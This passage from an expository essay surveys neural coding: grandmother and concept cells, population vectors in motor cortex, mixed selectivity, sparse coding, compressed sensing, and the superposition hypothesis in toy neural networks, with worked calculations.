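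Even in the joke, thousands of cells stand for the same person. A grandmother cell stands for only one thing, but other cells can stand for the same thing. The objection that people would forget their grandmothers if one cell died therefore applies only to the extreme version of the idea, in which only one cell stands for each person.

Unknown to Lettvin, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed such cells in 1967, calling them gnostic units. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had shown that cells at successive stages of the visual system respond to increasingly specific shapes, and Konorski supposed that later stages would end in single cells for faces, hands or places. The effects of brain damage also suggested this. Some patients lose the ability to recognize faces, and monkeys with damage to the inferior temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, have trouble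 telling objects apart by sight.

Gross's group soon found cells in this part of the monkey brain that responded selectively to hands and faces, and Konorski took them as confirmation. But even the most selective face cells usually responded to other faces too, though more weakly, and different cells responded to different aspects of a face. Gross concludes that a specialized group of cells may together represent each face. Physiologists found little evidence of similar cells for fruit or branches. Gross suggests that monkeys have more need to distinguish individual faces than individual bananas, and that faces are more alike.

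The British vision researcher Horace Barlow took a position between the two extremes in 1972. Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces the five "dogmas" from his article *Single Units and Sensation*. According to one, the senses represent a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. According to another, perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each of which signals something roughly as complex as the meaning of a word.

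In 1890, William James imagined a single "pontifical" cell on which everything in the mind converges. Barlow called his cells "cardinal" cells, because there are more cardinals than popes. Sejnowski (2021) explains in *Horace Barlow* that each cardinal cell signals its own combination of features, and that several of them together, rather than one alone, represent an object. This makes the code local for features but distributed for objects. With 1,000 cells, a fully local code, which uses one cell per object, can represent 1,000 objects. If each object instead activates ten of the cells, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible combinations.

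### Reading a movement from many cells

The motor cortex, which controls movement, has a much less selective code. In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos, Andrew Schwartz and Ronald Kettner reported on monkeys that reached from a central button to one of eight others around it. Of 282 neurons that they recorded, 224 followed a simple rule:

firing rate = b + k cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction, and *b* and *k* are constants for each cell. In one cell both constants were about 17 spikes per second. The cell fired at about 35 spikes per second for movements in its preferred direction, 17 for movements at right angles to it, and almost none for movements in the opposite direction. A rate of 26 would fit any movement at 60 degrees to the preferred direction, so this cell alone cannot specify where the arm is going.

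The researchers combined the cells by giving each one an arrow along its preferred direction. The arrow's length is the cell's firing rate minus *b*, and a negative length turns the arrow around. The sum of all the arrows is the population vector. Suppose four cells in a plane each have *k* = 15, and the arm moves to the right and 30 degrees upward:

| Preferred direction | Change in firing rate | Contribution (right, up) |
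|---|---|---|
| Right | +13 | (13, 0) |
| Up | +7.5 | (0, 7.5) |
| Left | −13 | (13, 0) |
| Down | −7.5 | (0, 7.5) |

The sum is (26, 15), which points 30 degrees above horizontal, although no cell prefers that direction. In the monkey, the population vector of all 224 cells was 15.8 degrees off on average. With 12 randomly chosen cells, the average error was 29.7 degrees. The researchers computed this sum, and their experiment does not show that the monkey's brain computes it too.

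This code is distributed, since every movement changes the activity of most cells and every cell takes part in most movements. But it is the reverse of superposition in the modern sense, because it uses 224 cells to represent a direction in space, which takes only three coordinates to describe.

### Cells that responded to one person

Recordings from people brought the grandmother cell back into discussion. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) studied eight patients with severe epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe to find where the patients' seizures began. This region includes the hippocampus and helps form new memories.

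In a first session, each patient looked at about 94 pictures of people, landmarks, animals and objects. In a second session, the researchers showed three to eight different pictures of each thing that had produced a response. They recorded 993 signals, 343 from single neurons and the rest from small groups of neurons that they could not separate. Both are called cells below. A response had to exceed the cell's average resting activity by five standard deviations to count.

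By this standard, 132 cells responded to at least one picture, and on average they responded to only 2.8 percent of the pictures. Of the 132, 51 responded to different pictures of the same thing, which was a person for 38 cells, a landmark for six, an animal for five and a food for two.

One cell fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, but not for the other 80 pictures, including some of her with the actor Brad Pitt. A cell in another patient fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name. A face and a written name have no visual features in common, so the cell must have responded to something more abstract. A small group of neurons in a third patient responded to the Sydney Opera House and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house.

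Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that they had found grandmother cells. Eight of the 51 cells responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. The researchers also thought that if only one person or object in the world could activate a given cell, they would be unlikely to find a picture of it within half an hour. Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* applies similar reasoning to the number of cells. If only one of the roughly one billion neurons in the region responded to Jennifer Aniston, the chance of finding it in a session that recorded about 47 cells would be about one in 20 million, so there must be many such cells.

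### What a hundred pictures can show

A short calculation shows how little a hundred pictures can establish. Suppose a cell responds to a fraction *a* of everything a person can recognize, and an experimenter shows *S* of these things at random. The probability that the cell responds to none of them is (1 − *a*)ˢ, and the probability that it responds to exactly one is *Sa*(1 − *a*)ˢ⁻¹. For a person who can recognize 20,000 things and sees 100 of them, this gives:

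| Things the cell responds to | No response | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.005%) | 99.5% | 0.5% | almost never |
| 20 (0.1%) | 90.5% | 9.1% | 0.5% |
| 108 (0.54%) | 58% | 32% | 10% |
| 520 (2.6%) | 7% | 19% | 74% |

So a cell that responds to 108 things would look like a grandmother cell in about three out of four experiments in which it responded at all. A real grandmother cell would almost always stay silent, so even if 95 percent of the cells were grandmother cells and the other 5 percent responded to 108 things each, about four out of five responding cells would come from the 5 percent.

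Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, used such probabilities to estimate *a* from the responses of 1,425 cells in 11 patients. Their estimate was 0.54 percent, and they considered anything from 0.2 to 1 percent likely. An adult can recognize perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 objects, so each cell would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them. About five million neurons in the region would respond to each object.

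They regarded this as an upper limit. Electrodes miss many cells that never fire during a session, and the pictures showed things the patients knew well, which may activate more cells than unfamiliar things do. It is also unclear what the percentage applies to. If the cells signal whether something is familiar or was seen recently, the relevant total might be a few hundred things instead of 20,000, and 0.54 percent of 300 is fewer than two.

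Waydo and colleagues also assumed that all cells have the same *a*, which fits their own data poorly. With *a* at 0.54 percent, about 16 cells should have responded in a typical session, but the average was only eight. The number of pictures that produced a response was 16, close to the predicted 18. A minority of cells must have produced most of the responses.

Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, got a much better fit to later recordings by assuming two groups of cells. They estimated that 7 percent of hippocampal cells respond to 2.6 percent of things and the other 93 percent to only 0.1 percent. On these figures, the small group produces two-thirds of all responses, so the cells that physiologists notice are unusual. Most cells would respond to perhaps 10 to 30 of the things a person can recognize, which is close to a local code. The model fitted other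 parts of the medial temporal lobe less well.

Estimates also depend on how researchers measure selectivity. Waydo and colleagues contrast their result with a figure of about 33 percent for cells in a visual area of the monkey brain. Such studies usually divide the square of a cell's average response by the average of its squared responses, a ratio that equals 1 for a cell that responds equally to everything. If a cell fires two spikes for each of 99 pictures and 20 spikes for one picture, its average is 2.18 and the average of the squares is 7.96, so the ratio is 2.18²/7.96, or about 60 percent. Counting only strong responses gives 1 percent for the same cell. Magyar and Collins warn that the ratio can reflect mostly variation among weak responses, and so hide a cell's strong preference for a few things.

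### The dispute over grandmother cells

In *Psychological Review* in 2009, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that critics had dismissed grandmother cells too quickly. He held that such cells were biologically plausible and that they fitted the recordings better than the distributed representations of parallel distributed processing did. Discover (2009) described his argument as a case for taking Lettvin's story of a fictional surgeon seriously.

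Bowers distinguished between what a cell responds to and what it stands for. In a well-known model of reading, every word has its own unit, but the unit for "time" also becomes partly active when the input is "tide". The model recognizes the word whose unit is most active. A recording from the "time" unit would therefore show responses to several words, even though the code is local. A cell that stands for Jennifer Aniston might likewise respond weakly to people who resemble her. Bowers also pointed out that many connectionists had denied that single units have a meaning of their own, which is hard to reconcile with a cell that fires for both Halle Berry's face and her name.

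David Plaut and James McClelland replied in 2010 that Bowers had defined distributed representations too narrowly. A distributed pattern can be sparse, and McClelland's theory of the hippocampus requires sparse patterns. They saw a more basic problem with giving each thing its own cell, which is deciding what counts as a thing. A person can think of grandmothers in general, of one grandmother, or of that grandmother in her kitchen last Sunday.

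Bowers's distinction is valid, but it makes a local code very hard to refute, because one can dismiss any extra response as incidental. The weaker responses are part of the code if they help to identify what the person is seeing and later cells use them. *The Value of Failure in Science*, a history of the idea, argues that showing that grandmother cells are possible is too weak a reason to accept them.

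Thomas and French found no reports of a patient who, like Portnoy, had lost the ability to recognize just one familiar thing, and they count this against grandmother cells having any causal role. This is weak evidence, because if the cells for one person are scattered among millions of others, no stroke or injury would destroy only those cells. Stronger evidence comes from patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of the brain, who Quian Quiroga and colleagues note can generally still perceive images normally. The cells for Aniston and Berry may therefore matter more for forming memories about people than for recognizing them.

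Rodrigo Quian Quiroga calls these neurons concept cells. In a 2010 reply to Bowers, he and Gabriel Kreiman described local and distributed codes as ends of a continuous scale, and suggested measuring how sparse each brain area's code is. They thought early sensory areas use dense codes and higher areas use sparser ones. Discover reports Quian Quiroga's estimate that about a million neurons respond to any one image, and that each neuron responds to a few dozen images.

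When a concept cell responds to several things, those things are often related. The day after the first recording, the Jennifer Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the sitcom *Friends*. *A theory of the brain*, an article in favor of local codes, lists one cell that fired for the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower, and another that fired for a spider and a snake. Quian Quiroga thinks the brain may link two concepts in memory through cells that respond to both. One could also say that each cell stands for a single broader concept, such as the women in *Friends*, and he regards the choice between these descriptions as a matter of wording.

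Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite the Kudrow response as evidence that neurons represent several concepts at once. But it differs from superposition as researchers describe it in artificial networks, where a polysemantic neuron can respond to things with no apparent connection. A shortage of neurons doesn't explain the response either. A billion neurons divided among 20,000 objects would leave 50,000 for each, more than Lettvin's surgeon found for a mother. If these cells each represent several concepts, it is probably because sharing is useful, not because there are too few cells. This argument may not apply to memories of particular events, since a person may have far more of those.

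### What groups of human cells carry

In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) recorded 4,917 cells in the medial temporal lobes of 25 patients. The patients saw 100 pictures, ten from each of ten categories. A computer program trained to identify a picture's category from the activity of many cells could also do so for pictures it had not been trained on. Cells that each respond strongly to few individual things can therefore collectively carry information about broad categories.

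*Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025) analyzed 721 neurons in 24 people who had to remember a picture and later match it. Each of five picture categories drew on a broad set of neurons, but any one neuron contributed only during brief intervals. Quian Quiroga and colleagues had counted spikes over a window of 0.7 seconds and accepted only strong responses. This method is good at finding highly selective cells but can miss information in the timing of weaker activity. The hippocampus may represent individual people with highly selective cells and broad categories with activity distributed across many neurons.

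Remembering that one has seen a picture before is a different task from recognizing what it shows. Earlier evidence that the hippocampus uses a sparse code for such memories came from one research group and one kind of test, in which patients saw a continuous series of words. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* (2025) tested for a sparse code in another group's recordings, in which patients judged whether images were old or new.

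### Cells that mix several variables

In the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, it is often difficult to say what a single neuron represents. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues analyzed 237 prefrontal neurons from monkeys that saw two of four objects, one after the other, and had to remember them in order. In one task the monkeys judged whether a second sequence was the same, and in the other they looked at the two objects in the correct order. With twelve possible sequences and two tasks, there were 24 conditions. Many neurons responded to combinations, for example to a certain object only when it came first and only in one of the tasks. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity.

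Such cells can make a decision possible that would otherwise require another stage of processing. Suppose an animal sees one of two pictures under one of two rules, and the second rule reverses the correct answer. One cell signals the picture, another signals the rule, and a later unit should fire only when exactly one of them is active:

| Picture cell | Rule cell | Mixed cell (active only for both) | Desired output | Picture + rule − 2 × mixed |
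|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No weighted sum of the first two cells can do this with a single threshold, just as no sum over single letters could separate "wig" and "leg" from "weg" and "lig". Adding the mixed cell solves the problem. A cell that only added the picture and rule signals would not help, because a later unit can already do that addition. The mixing has to be nonlinear, meaning that the cell's response to the combination differs from the sum of its responses to the parts.

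The benefit also has a geometric explanation. In the activity space of the first two cells, the four conditions are the corners of a square, and a straight line can sort them into two groups in only 14 of the 16 possible ways. The mixed cell adds a third dimension and lifts one corner out of the plane, so a flat surface can separate the four points in all 16 ways.

Rigotti and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the activity of the monkeys' neurons spanned across the 24 conditions. The number was close to the maximum when the monkeys answered correctly. It was lower when they made mistakes, mainly because of a loss of nonlinear mixing, even though the activity still carried information about which objects the monkeys had seen. This suggests that the monkeys needed the mixed responses to choose correctly, although a lapse of attention could have caused both the mistakes and the change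 in activity.

Adding dimensions also has the usual drawback of reducing the overlap between activity patterns. For example, a cell that fires only for one picture under one rule contributes nothing to what the animal knows about that picture under the other rule.

Mixed selectivity and superposition both produce neurons that respond to several things, but they change the number of dimensions in opposite ways. In the example, nonlinear mixing spreads two variables over three dimensions, whereas superposition represents many features in fewer dimensions. The monkey experiment had 237 neurons, but its 24 conditions can span at most 24 dimensions, so it gives no evidence that the cells held more features than there were neurons. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) notes that superposition typically leads to mixed selectivity, but mixed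 selectivity does not imply superposition, because rotating a local code also gives every neuron a mixed response.

Demonstrating superposition would require showing that more features can be recovered from a whole population than it has neurons. Counting the features and neurons in a recording can't show this either. If an electrode array records 50 neurons from someone who knows thousands of people and objects, there will be fewer recorded neurons than concepts, whatever code the brain uses.

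If brains do use superposition, it would complicate a common method in neuroscience, which compares two brains or networks by whether they find the same pairs of stimuli similar. Liu and colleagues calculated the effect for two systems that hold the same *n* features in *m* neurons each, but mix them in unrelated random ways. The expected similarity score is about

m / (m + n)

With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, the score is only about 0.09, where 1 is a perfect match, even though both systems represent the same features. To compare the features themselves, researchers first have to recover them from the mixed activity.

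## Sparse coding and the recovery of overlapping features

If only a few features are active at once, one can often recover them from the mixed activity. Sparse coding and compressed sensing explain how. Sparse coding began as a theory of vision and searches for a set of features that can describe each image with as few of them active as possible. Compressed sensing comes from signal processing and concerns how many measurements it takes to find the active features when the full set is known.

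### Between local and dense codes

Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, consider sparse codes a good compromise between local and dense codes. Like Barlow's cardinal cells, a sparse code uses combinations of a few active units, so it can represent far more things than a local code. A dense code offers even more patterns, but a brain could never use most of them because a lifetime does not contain that many experiences. A single layer of connections also often cannot learn to map each dense pattern to the right output.

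In 1990 Peter Földiák showed that a network can learn a sparse code from its input. Connections from the input follow Hebb's rule, while those between the coding units follow the opposite rule, so two units that are often active together come to inhibit each other. This stops the units from all learning the same common pattern. Each unit's threshold also adjusts to keep it from firing too often or too rarely. The resulting code loses little information, and its units respond to components of the input that are largely uncorrelated.

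### Learning features from photographs

The vision researchers Bruno Olshausen and David Field stated the goal as a single quantity to minimize. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field treat a patch of an image as a weighted sum of features:

I = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + a₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a small picture, and each *a* is the activity of that feature in this patch. They call the sum a "linear superposition", which here means only that the features add. The quantity to minimize is

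E = Σ(I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term sums the squared reconstruction error over all pixels. The second penalizes activity, with λ setting the weight of the penalty and σ serving as a scaling constant. One of their choices for *S*(*x*) was log(1 + *x*²). With σ = 1, two features with activities of 1 each have a total penalty of 1.39, while a single feature with an activity of 1.41 has a penalty of 1.10, although the squared activities add up to 2 in both cases. The penalty therefore favors a few strong activities over many weak ones. Minimizing the penalty alone would set every activity to zero, but the reconstruction term prevents this.

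Learning alternates between two steps. For each patch, the activities first settle at the values that minimize *E*. A feature's activity rises with its match to the image and falls with the activity of other features that overlap with it, so similar features compete to explain the same part of the patch. The features themselves then change slightly:

change in φᵢ = η × average of aᵢ(I − reconstruction)

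where η is the learning rate. Every active feature takes on a little of what the reconstruction missed.

Olshausen and Field tested the method on artificial images made from known components, and it found the components even when they overlapped. They then trained 192 features on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of nature in the American Northwest. After about 400,000 patches, most of the features looked like short edges or stripes, each with its own position, orientation and width. Simple cells, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex, respond to similar shapes. By contrast, principal components analysis, a standard method that uses orthogonal features, produces features that spread over the whole patch.

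The learned features were less elongated than the receptive fields of simple cells. They were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while the receptive fields were about twice as long as they were wide. The experiment shows that sparsity and accurate reconstruction are enough to produce edge-like features from natural images, but not that the brain learns them this way. Olshausen and Field also left open how to explain cells that prefer one direction of motion and the more complex cells at later stages of vision.

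### More features than dimensions

The set of features is called a dictionary. It is overcomplete if it has more features than the input has dimensions. The 1996 experiment used 192 features, fewer than the 256 pixels in each patch, but the method also allows overcomplete dictionaries.

An overcomplete dictionary offers many exact descriptions of the same input, and the penalty chooses among them. Suppose an image has only two pixels and the dictionary has three features: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). Using the absolute value as the penalty, one can compare two descriptions of each image:

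| Image | Description | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 × first + 1 × second | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 1.41 × third | 1.41 |
| (1, 0) | 1 × first | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1.41 × third − 1 × second | 2.41 |

The first feature is active for the image (1, 0) but inactive for (1, 1), although the first pixel is equally bright in both. No fixed weighted sum of the pixels, with or without a threshold at zero, gives the correct activities for every image. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field suggest that this competition between features might explain why real simple cells deviate slightly from a weighted sum of their inputs. In *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, Lewicki and Sejnowski derive an overcomplete dictionary from a probabilistic model of the data. In such a model, penalizing the absolute values of the activities amounts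 to assuming that most are close to zero and a few are large.

### How many measurements are enough

In 2006 Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao, and separately David Donoho, published the results that founded compressed sensing. The signal to be measured is a list *x* of *n* numbers, at most *k* of which are not zero. One records *m* weighted sums of these numbers, written *y* = *Ax*, instead of the numbers themselves. Each column of the table *A* is the direction of one feature in the space of measurements. If *m* is smaller than *n*, infinitely many lists fit the same measurements. The decoder chooses the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum, a problem that computers can solve efficiently.

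Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, summarize the classical result. For a suitable *A*, this decoder recovers every such list exactly from about

m = C × k × ln(n/k)

measurements, where *C* is a constant. With 10 active features out of 10,000, *k* ln(*n*/*k*) is 10 × ln 1,000, or about 69. That does not mean 69 measurements are enough. If *C* is 2, the number is 138, and if *C* is 10, it is 690. Either is far below 10,000, but with 2,000 active features the formula gives 3,200 before the constant, and a *C* of 4 would already require more measurements than there are features.

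The three colors in two units show how the decoder works. With red at full strength and green at 0.4, the earlier read-out missed the green. Because adding the same amount of all three colors leaves the units' activity unchanged, the lists that fit this activity are

(1 + t, 0.4 + t, t)

for red, green and blue. Since light cannot be negative, *t* must be at least zero. The sum of the list is 1.4 + 3*t*, which is smallest at *t* = 0, so the decoder recovers both strengths exactly.

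If negative amounts were possible, the decoder would fail. Setting *t* to −0.4 gives (0.6, 0, −0.4), which has a smaller sum of absolute values, 1.0 instead of 1.4. Both lists produce the same activity and have two active entries, so sparsity alone cannot determine which is right.

To guarantee that different lists with *k* active entries give different measurements, no combination of up to 2*k* features may cancel, because two such lists can differ in 2*k* places. Compressed sensing usually relies on a stronger condition, restricted isometry, which requires the measurements to preserve the squared length of every list with up to 2*k* active entries to within a fraction δ. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, cites a proof that recovery works whenever δ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, and that small errors in the measurements then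 cause only small errors in the result. Tables of random numbers very probably meet this condition if the number of measurements, *m*, is large enough, but a trained network need not meet it.

Listing the positions and values of ten active features takes only twenty numbers, fewer than compressed sensing needs. But as Vompa points out, a slight error in a listed position turns one feature into an unrelated one, whereas compressed sensing stores a sum of directions, where a similar error changes the recovered strengths only slightly.

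Matching pursuit is another suitable decoder. It finds the feature that best matches the measurements, subtracts that feature's contribution and repeats the search on what remains. Another decoder keeps the dictionary fixed and minimizes Olshausen and Field's quantity *E*, with the absolute value as the penalty. All of these decoders are nonlinear, because the evidence for one feature depends on which others are active.

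### Directions, recoverable features and linear read-outs

A claim that a thousand neurons have room for millions of features may refer to the number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit in the space, the number of features a good decoder can recover, or the number a simple linear read-out can use. These numbers can be very different.

The number of directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Garg and colleagues take *n* random directions in *m* dimensions and show that the chance of any two overlapping by more than μ is at most *n*² exp(−*m*μ²/2). As long as this is below 1, a suitable set must exist, which guarantees about

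n = exp(mμ²/4)

directions. For 1,000 dimensions and a maximum overlap of 0.3, that is nearly 6 billion. For an overlap of 0.2 it is 22,000, and for 0.1 it is only 12, which is useless because 1,000 exactly orthogonal directions would fit. (More directions can fit than the formula guarantees.) With 10,000 dimensions, an overlap of 0.1 already allows 72 billion.

These figures concern pairs of directions and do not guarantee that the active features can be identified from a sum of many directions. If ten active features each overlap by 0.2 with an inactive one, and all the overlaps are positive, the inactive feature has a reading of 2, twice that of a feature at full strength. Compressed sensing gives the limit for sums, which allows the dictionary to be exponentially large but requires the number of features active at once to stay below roughly *m* divided by a logarithm.

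A linear read-out takes the dot product of the activity with one fixed vector for each feature. For it to be accurate to within ε for every combination of *k* features, the overlaps have to be small enough even when they all have the same sign. Keeping each below ε/*k* achieves this, and random directions do so with probability at least 1 − δ if

m = (2k²/ε²) × (2 ln n + ln(1/δ))

where δ now stands for the chance of failure. Garg and colleagues also proved that no choice of directions and read-outs can do much better, so the required width grows nearly with the square of *k*. A bias and a ReLU do not remove this limit when the task is to tell active features from inactive ones in every case.

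Most combinations are not that unlucky, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. Vompa calculated that for any given combination, with directions chosen at random and no noise, a linear read-out needs only

m = (2k/ε²) × ln(2n/δ)

dimensions. For ten active features, an error of at most 0.5 and a 1 percent chance of failure, the formulas give:

| Features in the dictionary | k ln(n/k), before the constant | Linear read-out, a given combination | Linear read-out, every combination |
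|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 69 | 1,160 | 18,400 |
| 1 million | 115 | 1,530 | 25,800 |
| 1 billion | 184 | 2,080 | 36,800 |

The two columns for linear read-outs give sufficient widths, though smaller ones may also work. With 10,000 features, the guarantee for every combination requires more dimensions than features, so a local code would be better. With a million features, it requires only about one dimension for every 40 features.

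Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap for on-off features read by a single ReLU layer. If the active features are selected at random, the layer can identify up to about *m*/ln *n* of them, ignoring constants. If the layer has to work for every selection, the limit is about √*m*, even with the best-spaced directions. Random selection is a favorable assumption for language, where some features regularly occur together. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which may have similar directions that support each other's readings. A reader also has to understand "Christmas in July", where that support is missing.

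A linear read-out can also miss a feature that is easy to recover. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a single unit has an activity of +1 for one feature and −1 for another. One ReLU reads the positive part and another reads the negative part. They fail only when both features are active and cancel. If each feature is independently active 5 percent of the time, the ReLUs account for about 95 percent of the variation in each feature. The best linear read-out accounts for 50 percent, however rare the features are. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) therefore distinguishes linear superposition, where a linear decoder can recover a feature to a stated accuracy, from nonlinear superposition, where only a more complex decoder can.

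A linear read-out requires a vector that has little overlap with the directions of the other features, but the feature directions themselves don't have to be nearly orthogonal. Garg and colleagues constructed a code in which all the feature directions point almost the same way, by adding one large shared vector to each. The read-out vectors are nearly orthogonal to this shared vector, so it has little effect on the read-out.

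### Compressed sensing in the brain

A brain area could use compressed sensing to communicate with another area over few fibers. If only ten of 10,000 neurons are active at a time, several hundred axons carrying random mixtures of their activity could provide enough information to identify the ten. In theory, the receiving area could learn a sparse code directly from the mixtures, without information about how the signals were mixed. It would still need a nonlinear decoder, such as a network whose units compete.

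The theorists Surya Ganguli and Haim Sompolinsky applied the same mathematics to short-term memory. Ganguli and Sompolinsky, in *Short-term memory in neuronal networks through dynamical compressed sensing*, consider a network whose neurons feed back to one another, so that each input leaves a trace that changes at every step. If *v* is the pattern that an input of strength 1 produces at first, and *W* is the table of connection weights, the present activity is

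s₀v + s₁Wv + s₂W²v + …

where *s₀* is the current input, *s₁* the previous one, and so on. Every past moment has its own direction in the activity of the same neurons. If most of the inputs were zero and the connections keep the directions sufficiently distinct, a decoder can recover a sequence with more steps than the network has neurons.

The 2012 review *Compressed sensing, sparsity, and dimensionality in neuronal information processing and data analysis* covers both the brain's processing and methods for analyzing data about it. Researchers who choose their own measurements can make them random and run any decoder on a computer, but to show that the brain uses compressed sensing, they would have to find suitable connections and a circuit that does the decoding.

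### When nobody knows the features

Compressed sensing assumes a known dictionary. For a brain or a trained network, researchers have to infer the dictionary from the activity, and an accurate reconstruction does not prove that they have found the right one.

Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and are never active together. A dictionary with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) reconstructs both perfectly, but it needs two active entries for each feature, and the absolute values of their coefficients add up to 1.41 instead of 1. A sparsity penalty on this sum therefore favors the correct dictionary. But if the two features always occur together, a single entry for the combination gives a sum of 1.41 while separate entries give 2, so the penalty favors merging them.

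In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) combine sparse coding with identifiability theory, which studies when data determine the hidden variables behind them. They argue that, under certain assumptions, a network trained to classify its inputs represents those variables as a weighted sum of directions. Sparse coding can then recover the individual variables if few are active at once. To illustrate the first claim, they gave an image network a picture of an elephant, one of a pink ball and one of both. The network's activity for the combined picture was close to the sum of its activities for the other two. Ten further examples supported this result, while adding the pictures' raw pixels did not produce a similar match.

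The theory requires, among other things, that every hidden variable matters for the network's task and that the network loses none of them. Researchers cannot easily check these requirements without already knowing the variables. Shi and colleagues analyzed sparse autoencoders, networks that learn such dictionaries, and report that the best solutions match the true features only under strict sparsity conditions.

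Researchers often judge a dictionary by whether people can understand its features. Klindt and colleagues describe tests on vectors that represent words, where people saw several words that scored highly on one feature, along with an intruder they had to pick out. In one study, accuracy rose from 57 percent for the original vectors to 71 percent after sparse coding. In another, it was 92 percent with a sparse method and 46 percent with a standard method that did not enforce sparsity. Sparse features are easier for people to interpret, but a network may not use every feature that people can interpret, and it may use some that make little sense to them.

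## The superposition hypothesis in artificial neural networks

Sparse coding reached artificial networks through work on words with several meanings. Many language programs represent a word by an embedding, a vector of a few hundred numbers learned from the words around it. "Tie" can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match, but it has only one embedding. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved, for a simplified model of how text arises, that the embedding of such a word is roughly the sum of the vectors for its separate senses, weighted by their frequency. Shi and colleagues report that Arora's group recovered the senses with sparse coding. Elhage and colleagues know of no earlier reference to superposition in artificial networks than this work.

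In *Decoding The Thought Vector*, Goh (2016) applied the idea to activity inside networks and interpreted that activity as an encoding of a simpler, sparse structure. According to *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018), Goh used sparse coding to find interpretable features in a network that compresses and reconstructs its input and in an image-captioning network.

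In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues (2020) studied single neurons in a vision network. One neuron that detects cars connects to many polysemantic neurons in the next layer, including some that seem to detect dogs. Polysemantic neurons are common in language models too. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites a test in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 percent.

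### Many features through a narrow layer

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on invented data, so they knew every feature in advance. Each input is a list *x* of *n* numbers, one for each feature. A feature is zero with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into *m* hidden units, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then reconstruct it with the same weights in reverse:

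h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature in the space of the hidden units, so *Wᵀh* takes the dot product of the activity with every direction. The bias *b* shifts each reading up or down by a constant. Training minimizes the average of

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where *Iᵢ* is the importance of feature *i*.

In one experiment, 20 features had to pass through five units, and each feature was 70 percent as important as the one before. Without the final ReLU, the network kept only the five most important features, however sparse the features were. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always active, but kept more than five when the features became sparser. At first, it put less important features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At higher sparsity, other arrangements appeared and the most important features shared dimensions too.

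### Benefit against interference

The smallest version has two features and one hidden unit. Suppose each feature is active with probability *p*, the first has importance 1 and the second has importance *I*, which is at most 1. If the network keeps only the first feature and has no bias, it always reconstructs the second as zero. The average square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the loss is

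Ip/3

Alternatively, the unit can hold *x*₁ − *x*₂, the arrangement with opposite signs described earlier, which fails only when both features are active. Each reading is then too low by the smaller of the two values, whose average square is 1/6. The loss is

p²(1 + I)/6

| Chance that a feature is active | *I* = 1, second dropped | *I* = 1, both share | *I* = 0.1, second dropped | *I* = 0.1, both share |
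|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.017 | 0.046 |
| 10% | 0.033 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0018 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 | 0.00033 | 0.00002 |

Sharing is better when *p* is below 2*I*/(1 + *I*), or about 18 percent for the less important feature. The benefit of keeping a feature is proportional to *p*, but the interference is proportional to *p*² because it requires two active features. At the threshold, the best weight for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1. Elhage and colleagues found similar jumps in trained networks and called them phase changes. Shi and colleagues describe an exact calculation by Tom McGrath that shows another arrangement, in which two important features that are often active can point the same way.

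The ReLU is essential because without it, when only the first feature is active, the model would output −*x*₁ for the second, and vice versa. For equally important, rarely active features, these errors would increase the loss about twice as much as dropping one feature would.

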